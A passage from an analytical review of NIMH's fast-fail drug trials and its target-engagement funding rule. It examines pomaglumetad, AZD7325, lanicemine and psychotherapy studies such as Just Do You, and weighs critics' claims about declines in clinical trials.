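The PET study makes the failure more informative than that of tarenflurbil, the Alzheimer's drug that barely reached its target. Developers have good reason to give up on kappa blockers for depression, and *Depression in neurodegenerative disease* reports that no such trials are under way. But VENTURA alone did not settle the matter for Neumora, which paused its two remaining trials in the same week that Johnson & Johnson stopped but later completed them. The drug class ended up with five failures rather than one decisive test.

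Brain scans of a minority of participants could have made VENTURA's result much clearer. If aticaprant had the effect on the brain that FAST-MAS estimated, a comparison of about 95 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect was half as large, the comparison would have needed about 375 of the 951 people the two trials treated. NIMH requires this kind of second measurement in the confirmatory trials it funds, but the rule did not apply to VENTURA because Johnson & Johnson sponsored it.

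## What happened in the other drug trials run this way?

Aticaprant was the easiest to test of the three drugs in NIMH's fast-fail programme. *The NIMH ‘Fast-Fail Trials’ (FAST) Initiative* (Grabb, Hillefors and Potter, 2020) lists what the programme's selection committee wanted: a specific hypothesis, a PET tracer for the receptor, a measure of the drug's effect on brain function, and a selective compound that reaches the brain and is ready for human trials. Only aticaprant clearly met every criterion. The psychosis (FAST-PS) and autism (FAST-AS) programmes chose drugs that activate their receptors or strengthen the receptors' response, and nobody had made a PET tracer for those receptors. Both teams therefore had to infer engagement from a later signal in the brain, and neither got a clear answer about its drug.

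### Pomaglumetad and the glutamate theory of psychosis

When FAST-PS began, every drug for schizophrenia acted on the brain's dopamine pathways. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Lieberman, who led the programme, wanted to test drugs that act on glutamate instead. He complained in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *New "Fast-Fail" Initiative Takes Aim at Psychosis* that researchers running traditional trials "often didn't even know if the drug was hitting the intended target".

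That was true of the drug his team chose, pomaglumetad methionil. Ketamine and other NMDA blockers can cause psychotic symptoms in healthy people, and they also make neurons release more glutamate. Pomaglumetad activates two receptors, mGluR2 and mGluR3, that reduce glutamate release. If excess glutamate contributes to psychosis, the drug should help. It seemed to help in a Phase II trial at 40 mg twice a day, but larger trials at doses up to 80 mg twice a day were very disappointing. The developers had set the doses from drug levels in spinal fluid, relying on animal studies to judge what level would affect the brain. Nobody had checked whether those doses changed brain function in people, so the failure left the mechanism untested, as it had with tarenflurbil.

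Grabb and colleagues describe a later study in which healthy volunteers took a single dose of pomaglumetad a few hours before ketamine, and fMRI was used to see whether the drug dampened the brain's response to ketamine. A 40 mg dose had no visible effect. A 160 mg dose reduced the response on average, but it blocked the response completely in some people and not at all in others, and these differences were unrelated to the amount of drug in their blood. Pomaglumetad may therefore enter some people's brains much more easily than others'. The FAST-PS team wanted to know whether ten days of high doses would have a more consistent effect.

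### Why FAST-PS tested its scanner measures first

To show that a drug dampens the response to ketamine, researchers need a signal that ketamine changes strongly, because a small change leaves the drug little to reduce. They also need different scanners to give similar results, or pooling data from several sites adds noise.

The team therefore started with a trial of imaging methods. They gave ketamine or placebo to 65 healthy volunteers at three sites, almost twice as many people as originally suggested, so that they could compare three measures:

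- PharmacoBOLD, which uses fMRI to track the change in blood oxygen after a drug while the person rests.
- Magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the amount of glutamate and the related chemical glutamine in a brain region.
- fMRI during a memory task, on which people with schizophrenia had previously shown weak activity in two brain regions.

PharmacoBOLD was by far the most sensitive measure. *Proof of mechanism and target engagement of glutamatergic drugs* (Kantrowitz, Grinband and colleagues, 2020) reports its effect size as 5.4, meaning the ketamine and placebo groups differed by more than five times the typical spread of scores. Spectroscopy showed a moderate rise that disappeared within half an hour. Activity during the memory task did not change.

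The team chose pharmacoBOLD, which is more sensitive than spectroscopy but less specific. Spectroscopy measures glutamate, the chemical in the hypothesis, while pharmacoBOLD measures blood oxygen, which is several steps removed from it. Grabb and colleagues acknowledge that ketamine may alter blood oxygen partly through effects other than glutamate release. Heart rate may contribute, since Kantrowitz and colleagues found that it rose and fell with the pharmacoBOLD signal. They argue that it isn't the main cause, because anaesthetised animals on ventilators show similar brain responses. The effect size of 5.4 shows that pharmacoBOLD detects ketamine well, but it is much less certain how well it detects a change in glutamate, which is what pomaglumetad should produce.

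The preliminary trial also found that ketamine hardly changed some people's signal, although their blood contained as much of the drug as other people's. These people had little or no response for pomaglumetad to dampen. In the next stage, the investigators scanned volunteers on ketamine and enrolled only those whose signal rose by at least 0.5%. Across that trial and a companion study, 84% of 216 people qualified. Including the other 16% would have reduced any average effect by roughly 16%, and a trial needs about 40% more people to detect an effect that much smaller. A PET study of receptor occupancy does not have this problem, because it measures binding directly rather than through a person's response to a second drug.

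### Pomaglumetad changed symptoms but not the scan

For the main trial, Kantrowitz and colleagues randomly assigned 95 healthy volunteers at four centres to placebo or one of two doses of pomaglumetad for ten days. The lower dose, 40 mg twice a day, had seemed to work in Phase II. The higher dose was 160 mg twice a day, double the highest Phase III dose. Volunteers then had ketamine again in the scanner. The two primary outcomes were the pharmacoBOLD response in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, where ketamine's effect had been largest, and the score on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), which clinicians use to rate psychotic and other symptoms.

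Neither dose significantly reduced the brain response, but the high dose reduced the symptoms that ketamine produced, with an effect size of 0.44 against placebo (*p* = 0.04). Across individuals, the change in symptoms was unrelated to the change on the scan.

Kantrowitz and colleagues concluded that even the high dose may have been too low to engage the target properly. If so, the failed Phase III trials provide little evidence about whether activating these receptors helps people with schizophrenia. Grabb and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Phase III, provided pharmacoBOLD is a valid measure of engagement.

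A higher dose may not be practical, though. The high dose caused marked nausea and some vomiting, so the investigators had to build up to it over several days. They suggested adding a second drug to block the receptors outside the brain, if those cause the nausea. At 160 mg, a single dose had reduced the brain response in one study, but ten days of dosing did not in the other. The first result could have been chance, or the effect could wear off with repeated use, in which case a larger dose might not help.

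The trial was also too small to rule out moderate engagement. The team designed it to detect an effect size of 0.8 or more, and the final analysis compared 27 people on the high dose with 28 on placebo. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of that size has only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.5. Aticaprant passed its own fast-fail test with an effect size of 0.58 in the ventral striatum.

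### The dose problem in a companion trial

At about the same time, Kantrowitz and colleagues ran a second trial, which the drug company Taisho paid for. It tested TS-134, which activates the same receptors and is probably more potent. Sixty-three healthy volunteers took 20 mg, 60 mg or placebo once a day for six days at a single centre.

On the lower dose, the brain response to ketamine fell by 31% from the first scan to the second. This change was significant within the group, but the difference from the trial's own placebo group was not (*p* = 0.12), partly because only ten people on placebo had usable scans. In an unplanned analysis, the investigators added volunteers who had taken placebo in the pomaglumetad trial, and the difference was still just short of significance (effect size 0.50, *p* = 0.079). Positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and unusual thoughts, improved more clearly,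 with an effect size of 0.82 against the enlarged placebo group. The evidence for target engagement therefore comes mainly from comparing people with their own first scan, and the fall in FAST-MAS's placebo group is a reason to be careful with such comparisons.

The higher dose had no significant effect on the scan or on symptoms. Kantrowitz and colleagues suggest that the response rises with dose and then falls, and that the pomaglumetad dose was below the peak while the higher dose of TS-134 was above it. They cite studies in monkeys that found a similar pattern, and the receptors may become less sensitive when a drug occupies too many of them. This hypothesis could be right, but if a dose can fail by being either too low or too high, almost any pattern of results fits, and it is hard to say what would count against the target. NIMH's current requirement that the response rise with dose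 would prevent this problem, but it would also reject a drug whose response really did rise and then fall.

### What should a funder do when the scan and the symptoms disagree?

NIMH would have stopped pomaglumetad at this dose under the aticaprant trial's rule, which counted only the scan. Kantrowitz and colleagues instead recommended further work on this class of drugs, at better-chosen doses. Their paper names two primary outcomes but gives no rule for what to do if only one succeeds.

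The symptom result does not settle the matter by itself. It would not be significant after a simple correction for testing two doses. Nobody in the trial had schizophrenia, and at screening ketamine had raised volunteers' BPRS scores by fewer than four points on average. A drug that reduces this brief effect in healthy people may do nothing for a long-term illness.

The scan result isn't strong enough to reject the drug either. If pomaglumetad had a true effect of 0.5, a trial of this size would have missed it more often than not. In that case, a strict rule would have discarded a drug that did engage its target, based on a measure that may only partly reflect glutamate. A funder that wants a strict rule therefore has to pay for a trial large enough to make a null scan result informative. Grabb and colleagues accept this in principle, saying that a fast-fail trial should be able to rule out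 a compound with little risk of a false negative.

NIMH's *Fast-Fail Trials (FAST)* presents FAST-PS as a success that identified "a measure of the effectiveness of medications" that later trials could use. The word "effectiveness" overstates the result, since changes in pharmacoBOLD were unrelated to changes in symptoms in both trials. The team showed only that several sites can use pharmacoBOLD to detect a response to ketamine, which is still useful. Such methods have also spread slowly. *Pharmacological MRI*, a 2025 review, cites a survey in which only 6% of depression trials using fMRI measured the brain's immediate response to a drug.

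NIMH did not give up on pomaglumetad itself. Its 2020 workgroup lists the drug among the unapproved compounds that investigators had proposed to test under R61/R33 awards.

### AZD7325 in autism

FAST-AS targeted the social difficulties of autism, for which there was no drug treatment. The hypothesis involved GABA, the main chemical that makes neurons less active. Small post-mortem studies had found changes in the GABA system of autistic people, and brain scans had shown lower GABA levels in several regions. Benzodiazepines such as lorazepam strengthen GABA's effects, but they cause sedation, cognitive problems and dependence, so they are a poor choice for children, whom the programme was eventually meant to treat.

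AZD7325 acts more selectively, on receptors that contain the alpha-2 or alpha-3 subunit, and was supposed to avoid those side effects. It had already failed in two anxiety trials, again without clear evidence that the doses were adequate. According to Grabb and colleagues, doses above 5 mg occupied more than 70% of GABA-A receptors, the family that includes its targets. This evidence was weaker than aticaprant's. Because the tracer was a labelled benzodiazepine, researchers could only infer how far the drug had occupied its intended receptors. *GABAA receptor occupancy by subtype selective GABAAα2,3 modulators* also gives occupancy figures for only four people.

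The FAST-AS team measured AZD7325's effect with EEG, which is cheap and already common in autism research. In an earlier study, healthy people who took 10 mg of the drug had less activity in two slow EEG rhythms, delta and theta. Lorazepam also reduced theta but increased delta, so AZD7325 seemed to have a distinctive EEG signature.

The investigators first tried to find autistic people whose brain activity differed from that of healthy people. They compared 12 autistic people with 38 healthy controls and combined three EEG measures into a test that correctly classified 80% of the autistic people and 70% of the controls. Using the test as an entry requirement excluded 17% of candidates. A profile based on 12 people may not hold up in others, though selecting patients this way makes sense in principle. The autistic people who had the profile also showed no obvious clinical differences from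 those who did not. Selection by biomarker can also fail at a later stage. Magaraggia and colleagues give the example of ALTO-100, a depression drug that missed its primary endpoint in a Phase IIb trial of patients chosen by a biomarker.

Thirty-eight autistic adults then took a single 5 mg dose of AZD7325 or placebo. Delta and theta activity had both fallen in healthy people, but in the autistic adults delta fell and theta rose. Grabb and colleagues call theta the primary EEG endpoint and say the opposite result could come from the dose, the equipment, the analysis or the patients. They still read the findings as evidence that 5 mg was enough to produce a response in the brain.

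That is probably fair, but target engagement requires the change that the investigators predicted, not just any response. Only the change in delta activity matched the earlier study, and it was the least certain. The difference between drug and placebo in delta activity fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* < 0.10), while the differences in theta, alpha and beta activity passed it. Researchers can choose from many EEG rhythms and scalp locations, so some differences are likely to appear by chance. Grabb and colleagues themselves say that without standard methods, nobody can tell whether two studies disagree because of the participants or the analysis.

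The second part of the trial tested longer use. Participants took increasing doses for six weeks, up to 15 mg twice a day, and theta activity again increased. But blood tests showed that a significant number of the people assigned to the drug had little or none of it in their bodies, even though they had reported taking it. If the team had relied on pill diaries, as ordinary trials do, they would have missed this problem and read too much into the six-week results.

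Grabb and colleagues say that a repeat trial should include several doses and a group taking a benzodiazepine. If that group showed the usual benzodiazepine pattern, the team would know that its EEG equipment was working. In 2019, AstraZeneca licensed AZD7325 to Baergic Bio for development in other brain disorders. NIMH looked for similar drugs from other companies so that the autism work could continue.

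### Lanicemine under an R61/R33 award

After the first fast-fail contracts, NIMH moved most early drug trials to R61/R33 awards, in which investigators choose the drug and design the study. The lanicemine trial in PTSD shows what such a design has to contain. Lijffijt and colleagues describe NIMH's requirement in four parts:

1. A functional mechanism that is probably connected both to the illness and to recovery. Here it is sensitisation, in which trauma leaves a person overreacting to later stress.
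2. A treatment that probably acts on a target that influences this mechanism. Lanicemine blocks NMDA receptors, and blocking them reduces sensitisation in animals.
3. A biomarker to show that the treatment engages the target. The team used several EEG measures.
4. A biomarker to show that the treatment changes the functional mechanism. The team used the startle response under threat.

This separates target engagement from proof of mechanism more clearly than the 2020 workgroup did. If a drug met the third requirement but failed the fourth, the investigators would know that targeting the receptor was probably not the right way to reduce sensitisation.

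Support for the first requirement was fairly thin, since the difference in startle between people with PTSD and healthy people came from a study with only 16 patients. The evidence that NMDA blockers can help was better, because a single infusion of ketamine had reduced PTSD symptoms within a day. But ketamine also affects opioid and other receptors, so its benefit does not show which receptor matters. Lanicemine has few such effects, which makes it a better test of whether blocking NMDA receptors helps. It also seems easier to tolerate. About 1% of depressed patients who took it had high scores for dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), compared with half of those given ketamine in another study.

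The aticaprant team selected people by their answers to a questionnaire about pleasure. Lijffijt and colleagues required symptoms and an abnormal physiological measure, a startle score at least two standard deviations above the healthy average. They expected about 60% of people with PTSD to meet this threshold. The requirement makes a null result more informative, because the result can't be explained by patients lacking the exaggerated startle that the drug was meant to reduce.

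The lanicemine trial had only 24 people, in two groups. The team planned to judge the result by the probability that the drug's effect was larger than 0.4, and based the sample size on a probability of at least 75%. In their simulations, a trial of 20 people had an 82% chance of showing that lanicemine was superior. An ordinary significance test with 20 people would need a true effect of about 1.3 to have a similar chance. The difference comes mostly from accepting weaker evidence. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to run a second small trial, but not when claiming that a mechanism is established.

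The trial also tested only one dose of lanicemine, 100 mg, although NIMH demanded dose-dependent engagement. The team took blood samples, so they could have checked whether brain response was related to drug levels, but with about a dozen people on the drug, they could have detected only a very strong relation. The team had randomised 23 of the 24 participants when the protocol appeared in December 2019.

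### Were the fast-fail trials fast, or cheap?

NIMH promoted the programme partly for its speed. An archived description, *Fast-Fail Trials (FAST)*, described it as "a quick way to test" compounds and drop those that missed their targets, to avoid "unnecessary time and cost".

The aticaprant trial took four and a half years from the award of the contract to the end of the study. Nearly two of those years passed before the first participant enrolled. Insel and Gogtay put the median time to reach that point at about ten months for NIMH trials overall. FAST-PS took longer overall than the aticaprant trial. NIMH awarded its contract in 2012, and the pomaglumetad trial finished in April 2019, after the team had developed its imaging method. Collecting the data in the autism trial took only a year.

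Grabb and colleagues attribute the long start-up of the aticaprant trial to separate ethics boards at each site, an independent safety board, subcontracts, and scanner calibration. Some members of NIMH's 2020 workgroup complained about heavy oversight, which included NIMH staff taking part in decisions about targets, compounds and trial design. Other members had found the process efficient. The workgroup thought cooperative agreements, in which NIMH staff take part in a study without the legal detail of a contract, might be quicker for some trials. It also liked the idea of paying sites for each patient they enrolled.

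Grabb and colleagues, who all worked at NIMH, still count the speed as a success, because the teams collected their data within one to three years and NIH grants normally run for five. But that comparison leaves out the start-up period, and the aticaprant trial was barely faster than an ordinary grant once it is included. Some of the delay won't recur, though, because later teams can reuse the scanning procedures and NIMH now knows more about running such trials.

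The cost is harder to judge because none of these accounts includes NIMH's final spending. The Transmitter's *Funding agency seeks success in ‘fast-fail’ clinical trials* reported that the autism contract would be worth up to $9 million, nearly half of the $19 million median cost of a pivotal trial cited earlier. At that price, a screen that prevents one pivotal trial for each drug it rejects would have to reject about 47% of drugs to pay for itself. In the invented example, screening all 100 drugs would cost $900 million, most of the $1.05 billion that the useful screen saved. The $9 million is a ceiling and included building a team and developing methods, so a routine screen should be much cheaper. Sparing patients from useless trials can also justify the expense. But the financial case depends on keeping each test cheap, and the first contracts didn't show that NIMH could do that.

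The programme kept its trials small. The three main drug trials enrolled 89, 95 and 38 people, while each VENTURA trial treated more than 400. The small samples are one reason the results were hard to interpret.

Companies took up the approach. Takeda used the aticaprant trial's reward game in a smaller study of another drug, TAK-041, in people with schizophrenia. But Grabb and colleagues doubt that companies would have pursued kappa blockers so readily if the scan results had improved and the anhedonia questionnaire scores had not. If they are right, symptoms still strongly influenced decisions that were supposed to depend on mechanism.

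None of the three contracts produced a quick and convincing reason to drop a drug, the result the programme was named for. Aticaprant passed its trial but later failed, pomaglumetad's null result led to calls for a different dose, and AZD7325's EEG results were too ambiguous to support a decision. Three trials are too few to show that the method cannot reject a drug, but they suggest that rejecting one requires a better measure and a larger sample than passing one.

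| Drug and dose | People randomised | Did it engage its target? | Did symptoms improve? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomaglumetad, 40 mg twice a day (FAST-PS) | 95 healthy volunteers, across both doses and placebo | No significant effect on the scan | Not on total ketamine-induced symptoms | Investigators judged the dose too low |
| Pomaglumetad, 160 mg twice a day (FAST-PS) | Same trial | No significant effect on the scan | Yes, ketamine-induced symptoms fell (0.44) | Investigators recommended more work on dose |
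| TS-134, 20 mg a day (Taisho) | 63 healthy volunteers, across both doses and placebo | Possibly; significant only against people's own first scans | Yes, positive symptoms fell (0.82, enlarged placebo group) | Investigators recommended further study |
| TS-134, 60 mg a day (Taisho) | Same trial | No significant effect | No significant effect | Investigators judged the dose too high |
| AZD7325, single 5 mg dose, then six weeks (FAST-AS) | 38 autistic adults | Unclear; EEG changed, but theta moved the opposite way from the earlier study | Grabb and colleagues give no symptom results | AstraZeneca licensed it to Baergic Bio for other disorders |
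| Lanicemine, three 100 mg infusions (R61/R33) | 23 of a planned 24 people with PTSD symptoms by December 2019 | Protocol only | Protocol only | Second phase depended on the R61 result |

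## What did the rule do to psychotherapy research and to NIMH's other trials?

In NIMH's drug trials, researchers could look for a change in the target with PET, fMRI or EEG. Most trials under the rule have no such measurement, because they test psychological treatments and mental health services, whose targets are beliefs, skills and relationships. Researchers usually measure these by asking people questions.

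### When the target is a skill or a habit

Joshua Gordon told Psychiatric News in 2018 that psychosocial researchers had accepted target measurement faster than drug researchers. He preferred targets in the brain but accepted any that would test the idea behind a treatment. In NIMH's trials of cognitive training for young people at high risk, learning the skills counted as engaging the target. In a trial of text messages to prevent relapse in schizophrenia, the targets were whether patients took their medication and how well they communicated with their providers.

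The two-by-two table also applies to these everyday targets. If the messages got patients to take their pills but the patients relapsed just as often, missed pills were probably not the main cause of relapse. But anyone testing such a programme would probably have recorded pill-taking anyway, so the rule may have added little work and little information to trials like this.

### A worked example: Just Do You

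Beliefs are harder to measure than pill-taking. *Engagement intervention versus treatment as usual for young adults* (Munson, Jaccard and colleagues, 2020) describes an NIMH-funded pilot trial of Just Do You, a programme for people aged 18 to 34 with serious mental illness, many of whom start treatment and soon drop out. The programme tries to keep them in treatment with two 90-minute sessions around the time they join a psychiatric day programme. A clinician runs the sessions with a "recovery role model", someone about ten years older who has a mental illness and uses services. Participants hear the role model's story, watch a video of a celebrity who has had treatment, make art about their past experiences, and learn what the services do.

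The team's theory was that people stay in treatment if they see it in a certain way, and it named five targets:

- beliefs about whether treatment helps, including whether staff can be trusted
- image, meaning what using services would suggest about them to others (this is where stigma comes in)
- emotions such as hope and fear
- confidence that they can keep going
- whether people who matter to them would approve

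All five measures were questionnaires. In one item, participants reported how much they trusted that staff were sincerely trying to improve their mental health. The team measured the outcome by combining questionnaires about commitment to treatment with clinic attendance records.

The team also set out in the protocol how they would respond to a failure at each link. If the programme did not change a target, they would revise the part meant to change it. If a target changed but was unrelated to engagement with treatment, they would drop that target and shorten the programme. Dropping a target for this reason is risky in a pilot, because a small trial can easily miss a real relation.

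Munson's team planned to recruit 195 people at four sites but recruited 121, and randomly assigned them to Just Do You or the usual intake process. *Impact of a brief intervention to improve engagement in a recovery program* (Munson, Jaccard and colleagues, 2022) reports the results after three months. People in Just Do You had attended more in the previous two weeks (effect size 0.56), were more committed to treatment ("buy-in", 0.50), and scored much higher on personal recovery (1.15).

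The results for the targets were mixed. The groups differed on stigma, trust in providers, providers' perceived expertise, and beliefs about the benefits of treatment, but not on hope, confidence or emotional reactions to treatment, although both sessions were supposed to raise hope.

This is more useful than knowing only that attendance rose, because the developers can see which parts of the three-hour programme to work on. The mixed pattern also gives a little more reason to trust the questionnaire answers. Participants knew which group they were in, and after three hours of hearing that services can help, they may have felt they ought to agree. But if they had simply been giving favourable answers, they would probably have reported more hope as well.

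The evidence that the targets produced the benefit is much weaker. The protocol called for measuring the targets right after the sessions and engagement three months later, so that the supposed cause came first. But the published comparisons use three-month measurements for both, and by then people who had enjoyed the day programme might have come to trust its staff.

Munson and colleagues also conclude that Just Do You improved recovery largely by raising buy-in, but this is hard to reconcile with their effect sizes. Buy-in rose by half a standard deviation. Even if buy-in and recovery were perfectly correlated within each group, that rise could account for an effect on recovery of only 0.5, less than half of the 1.15 they found. Perhaps they standardised the two effects differently. Otherwise, most of the benefit came from something other than buy-in, or the recovery result is inflated.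 An effect of 1.15 from three hours of orientation would be remarkable, since pramipexole's effect on anhedonia was 0.62 after nine weeks.

The team is at least using what it learned. *A Brief Engagement Intervention Adapted for Racial and Ethnic Minority Young Adults* describes a follow-up trial of three possible additions to the programme, all of which address cultural and structural issues.

### Experiments on single components of therapy

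A research group at University College London has shown how much more precisely psychologists can measure a target outside the clinic. In *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms*, Norbury, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested two exercises from cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT) online, each against a matched control.

The first exercise was goal setting, which therapists use to get depressed people active again. It could work by making rewards seem more attractive or by making effort seem less burdensome. To separate these effects, the researchers used a game in which players choose between an easy option worth a few coins and a harder one worth more. Players earn the coins by pressing a button fast enough, then receive them as a cash bonus. A statistical model uses each person's choices to estimate how much effort puts them off and how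 much reward attracts them.

Participants played once, read about either realistic goals or types of computer games, and played again. Goal setting made people less sensitive to effort in both the first sample of 100 people (a change of −0.31 in the model's units) and the second sample of 102 (−0.37). Reward sensitivity rose slightly in the second sample only.

The second exercise was cognitive restructuring, in which people learn to question their first explanation of an event. It made them less likely to blame themselves when everyday things went wrong. In a further study of about 400 people, the researchers tested each exercise on both measures, and each changed only the measure it targeted. If the exercises had worked only by cheering people up or holding their attention, each should have changed both measures.

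This is unusually good evidence of target engagement by NIMH's standards, with a control group, a replication and a test of specificity. But in the second round the researchers measured sensitivity to effort while the exercise was still going on, which weakens the evidence. The goal-setting group chose a coin target before each block and watched their progress towards it on the screen, while the control group rated how much they liked various games. People may choose harder options while they can see a progress bar, then return to their old habits once it is gone.

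The experiments also tested only effects on the target. About 31% of participants had clinical levels of low mood, but the researchers were not treating them, and nobody knows whether becoming less sensitive to effort in a game helps anyone recover from depression. Just Do You, by contrast, improved something that matters in a real clinic, but the evidence for how it did so is weak. It is hard for one team to produce both kinds of evidence within about five years, as NIMH's two-phase award requires.

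### Is psychotherapy a bad fit for the rule?

The editorial *How We Got Here* accepts target engagement for drugs that bind to a known receptor, but argues it suits psychotherapy badly. Good therapy changes symptoms, relationships, communication and a person's sense of identity, which nobody can reduce to one measurable target. According to the editorial, the rule has therefore pushed researchers towards narrow treatments, such as a computer program that trains people to associate themselves with positive ideas. Meanwhile, basic questions go unanswered: how many sessions people need, what to try after a first therapy fails, and how much of the benefit comes from things all therapies share.

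The last of these is the hardest for NIMH to answer. If most of the benefit comes from a sympathetic and competent therapist, a trial built around a target specific to one therapy will tend to measure the wrong thing. NIMH would accept the relationship with the therapist as a target, but every decent therapy engages it, so it would not help anyone choose between therapies.

The computer program is a less convincing example. The trial the editorial cites tested whether the program could prolong the antidepressant effect of a ketamine infusion, which is a clinical question, and an important one for patients whose relief wears off.

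John Markowitz, a psychiatrist at Columbia who studies psychotherapy, has made the most sustained case against the policy. Markowitz and Friedman (2020) wrote in *NIMH's Straight and Neural Path* that NIMH will not fund a clinician's treatment research without a demonstrated brain mechanism. For example, they wrote, NIMH would no longer fund a study of whether treating depressed parents improves their children's health. They added that psychotherapy researchers, including Markowitz, had turned to the National Cancer Institute, and that young clinicians were giving up research because they saw no career in it.

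This misstates the rule. Neither Just Do You nor the text-message trials had a brain measure, and a study of depressed parents could name the parents' mood or their behaviour towards the child as its target. But the claim may still fairly describe how applicants saw their chances. Gordon said openly that he preferred brain-based targets, and a researcher deciding whether to spend months on an application will take a director's preferences seriously.

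In *Lost in Translation*, Markowitz and Milrod (2022) criticized the R61/R33 award itself, which they said seemed "almost engineered to minimize assessment of meaningful clinical outcomes". This is partly true of the first phase, since a project can pass it without helping anyone. But researchers must look for a sign of clinical benefit in the second phase, and must find one in the confirmatory trials that follow.

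### Did useful trials go unfunded?

E. Fuller Torrey, a psychiatrist who specialises in schizophrenia, and two co-authors searched the federal trials registry for schizophrenia treatment trials funded by NIMH (Torrey, Yolken and Lamb, 2019, *NIMH Drug Trials for Schizophrenia*). The number fell from 38 in 2005–2007 to 21 in 2015–2017. Only two of the 21 tested a drug meant to improve symptoms. Almost all the others tested brain stimulation or psychosocial treatments such as cognitive training.

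*The Continuing Decline of Clinical Research on Serious Mental Illnesses at NIMH* (Torrey, Simmons and colleagues, 2021) and *The NIMH Research Portfolio* (Torrey, Simmons and Dailey, 2023) later extended the count to other disorders.

| NIMH-funded drug trials | 2006–2009 (4 years) | 2016–2019 (4 years) | 2017–2022 (6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Bipolar disorder | 14 | 0 | 1 |
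| Depression | 17 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 59 | 6 | 14 |

The fall is too large to be explained by counting errors, though searching the registry by diagnosis may miss trials that recruit across diagnoses, as the aticaprant trial did. The number of new depression trials also seems to have recovered somewhat. If at most four began in 2017–2019, at least eight began in the next three years, or nearly three a year, compared with about four a year in 2006–2009. But part of this recovery may not be real, because the last search used the term "depression", which is broader than the "major depressive disorder" used in the earlier one.

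It is much harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because at least three other things were happening.

NIMH was already cutting its spending on trials, which fell by 35% between 2009 and 2013, the year before the rule, according to Insel and Gogtay. If the number of drug trials had also fallen by 35%, it would have gone from 59 to about 38, so the earlier cuts probably explain some of the drop in drug trials, but far from all of it.

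Companies were also running fewer trials, though no rule about targets bound them. Torrey, Yolken and Lamb found that industry trials for schizophrenia fell by 59% between 2005–2007 and 2015–2017, while NIMH's fell by 45%. NIMH looks no worse than industry on that comparison, but it looks much worse on drug trials alone, where its schizophrenia trials fell from 28 to 2.

In 2020, NIMH was also still leaving confirmatory drug trials to companies, even when an applicant had measured the target well. This policy may well have stopped more drug trials than the target requirement did, but the critics hardly mention it.

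Gordon (2019), in *NIMH Supports Evidence-Based Treatments for Schizophrenia*, replied to Torrey without disputing the numbers. Torrey's group had written that the policy demanded "specific biological targets" and had objected to restricting them to genetics or neural circuits. They proposed drugs that act on the immune system, hormones such as estrogen, and probiotics. Many of the immune drugs are off patent, so companies have no reason to test them. Gordon answered that targets did not have to be genes or circuits, and that all of these treatments would suit the rule perfectly because their effects are easy to measure.

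Gordon was right about the rule, but the immune and hormone trials did not appear. Torrey, Simmons and Dailey found only one schizophrenia drug trial for 2017–2022, which tested whether clozapine, a decades-old drug, prevents violent behaviour. Perhaps nobody proposed immune and hormone trials, or perhaps NIMH's reviewers rejected them, for lack of a convincing target or for another reason. A registry doesn't show which happened, because it lists only trials that go ahead. NIMH's files on rejected applications would answer the question, but neither side has published an analysis of them.

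The clozapine trial and the one bipolar trial, which compared ketamine with a sedative in suicidal patients in an emergency department, show that NIMH still pays for drug trials with plainly clinical aims. Post (2022) exaggerated when he wrote, in *Stigma Kills Psychiatric Patients and Is Now Killing Clinical Research Too*, that NIMH "has stopped funding clinical trials".

The critics' complaints also partly conflict. Torrey objects that NIMH's schizophrenia trials are nearly all psychosocial or use devices, while *How We Got Here* claims that NIMH has effectively eliminated funding for randomised trials of psychotherapy. Both could be partly right if NIMH funds cognitive training, apps and engagement programmes but seldom funds comparisons of established talking therapies. Checking this would require a count of psychotherapy trials by type, before and after 2014, which the psychotherapy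 critics do not provide.

### The claim that 90% of the budget goes to neuroscience

Several critics say that about 90% of NIMH's budget now goes to neuroscience and 10% to clinical research. The 10% figure seems to come from Insel, and it matches the share of the budget that he and Gogtay reported for clinical trials in 2014. Markowitz and Friedman say that psychotherapy research received 5.4% of the total, which equals 10% multiplied by 54%, the psychosocial share of those trials.

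If that is the source, the figure cannot support the claim. Trials are only one kind of clinical research, so the other 90% would include neuroscience as well as studies of services and of how illnesses develop. The figure is also from 2014, when 185 of the 246 trials were continuing from earlier years, so it reflects NIMH before the rule more than after it. Torrey, Simmons and colleagues suggest that the clinical share may since have fallen to about 5%, but they estimated this by adjusting the 10% based on declines they found elsewhere.

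The critics also tend to treat three policies as one. NIMH moved money towards basic research from the late 1990s, launched RDoC around 2009, and began to require target engagement in 2014. Only the last is a rule about how to run trials, and NIMH could have kept it while doubling its spending on trials. It had some money to do so, since its budget rose from $1.5 billion in 2016 to $2.1 billion in 2021. Over the same years, the number of its schizophrenia grants of all kinds fell from 496 to 389. A rule about trials can't explain much of that drop, which suggests NIMH's priorities had shifted more broadly.

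### Did researchers add mechanism measures to please reviewers?

Markowitz and Milrod say that too many academics, afraid of offending NIMH, have "ambivalently accommodated" to its funding stream. *How We Got Here* similarly describes researchers as pressed into reductionist designs. This has probably happened in at least some cases. When a funder pays only for trials with a target, people who want to run a trial will find one, and NIMH's definition is broad enough to make that easy.

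Both papers support the charge only with their authors' experience, though, and Just Do You is a counterexample. Munson's team published the theory behind Just Do You's five targets in 2012, two years before the rule. A better test would compare applications by the same researchers before and after 2014, or check whether teams that failed to move a target went on to change their treatment. Just Do You's developers are testing changes, whereas a team that had added a questionnaire to satisfy reviewers would be more likely to report the result and carry on as before.

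Gordon argued in defence of the rule that the old system wasted money too. He told Psychiatric News that NIMH had spent a great deal on "me too" trials that produced "negative result after negative result" without ruling out any hypothesis. That is a good argument for measuring targets, but a weaker one for making researchers name a target they do not believe in, because nobody learns anything from a negative result about such a target.

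### How many projects passed, and what came of them?

Neither Gordon's reply nor his critics' papers give the share of R61 projects that went on to the R33 phase. That share is the obvious way to judge R61/R33 awards and would be useful, but a high or low figure would be ambiguous. If nearly every project passed, the treatments might be good or the criteria might be too easy.

The possible savings are easier to work out. If a project spends the same amount in each of its five years, stopping it at the two-year test saves three-fifths of its budget. NIMH would therefore save 12% of its planned spending on all the projects if 80% of them passed, and 30% if half did. Whether that is worth the lost projects depends on how many of them would have helped patients.

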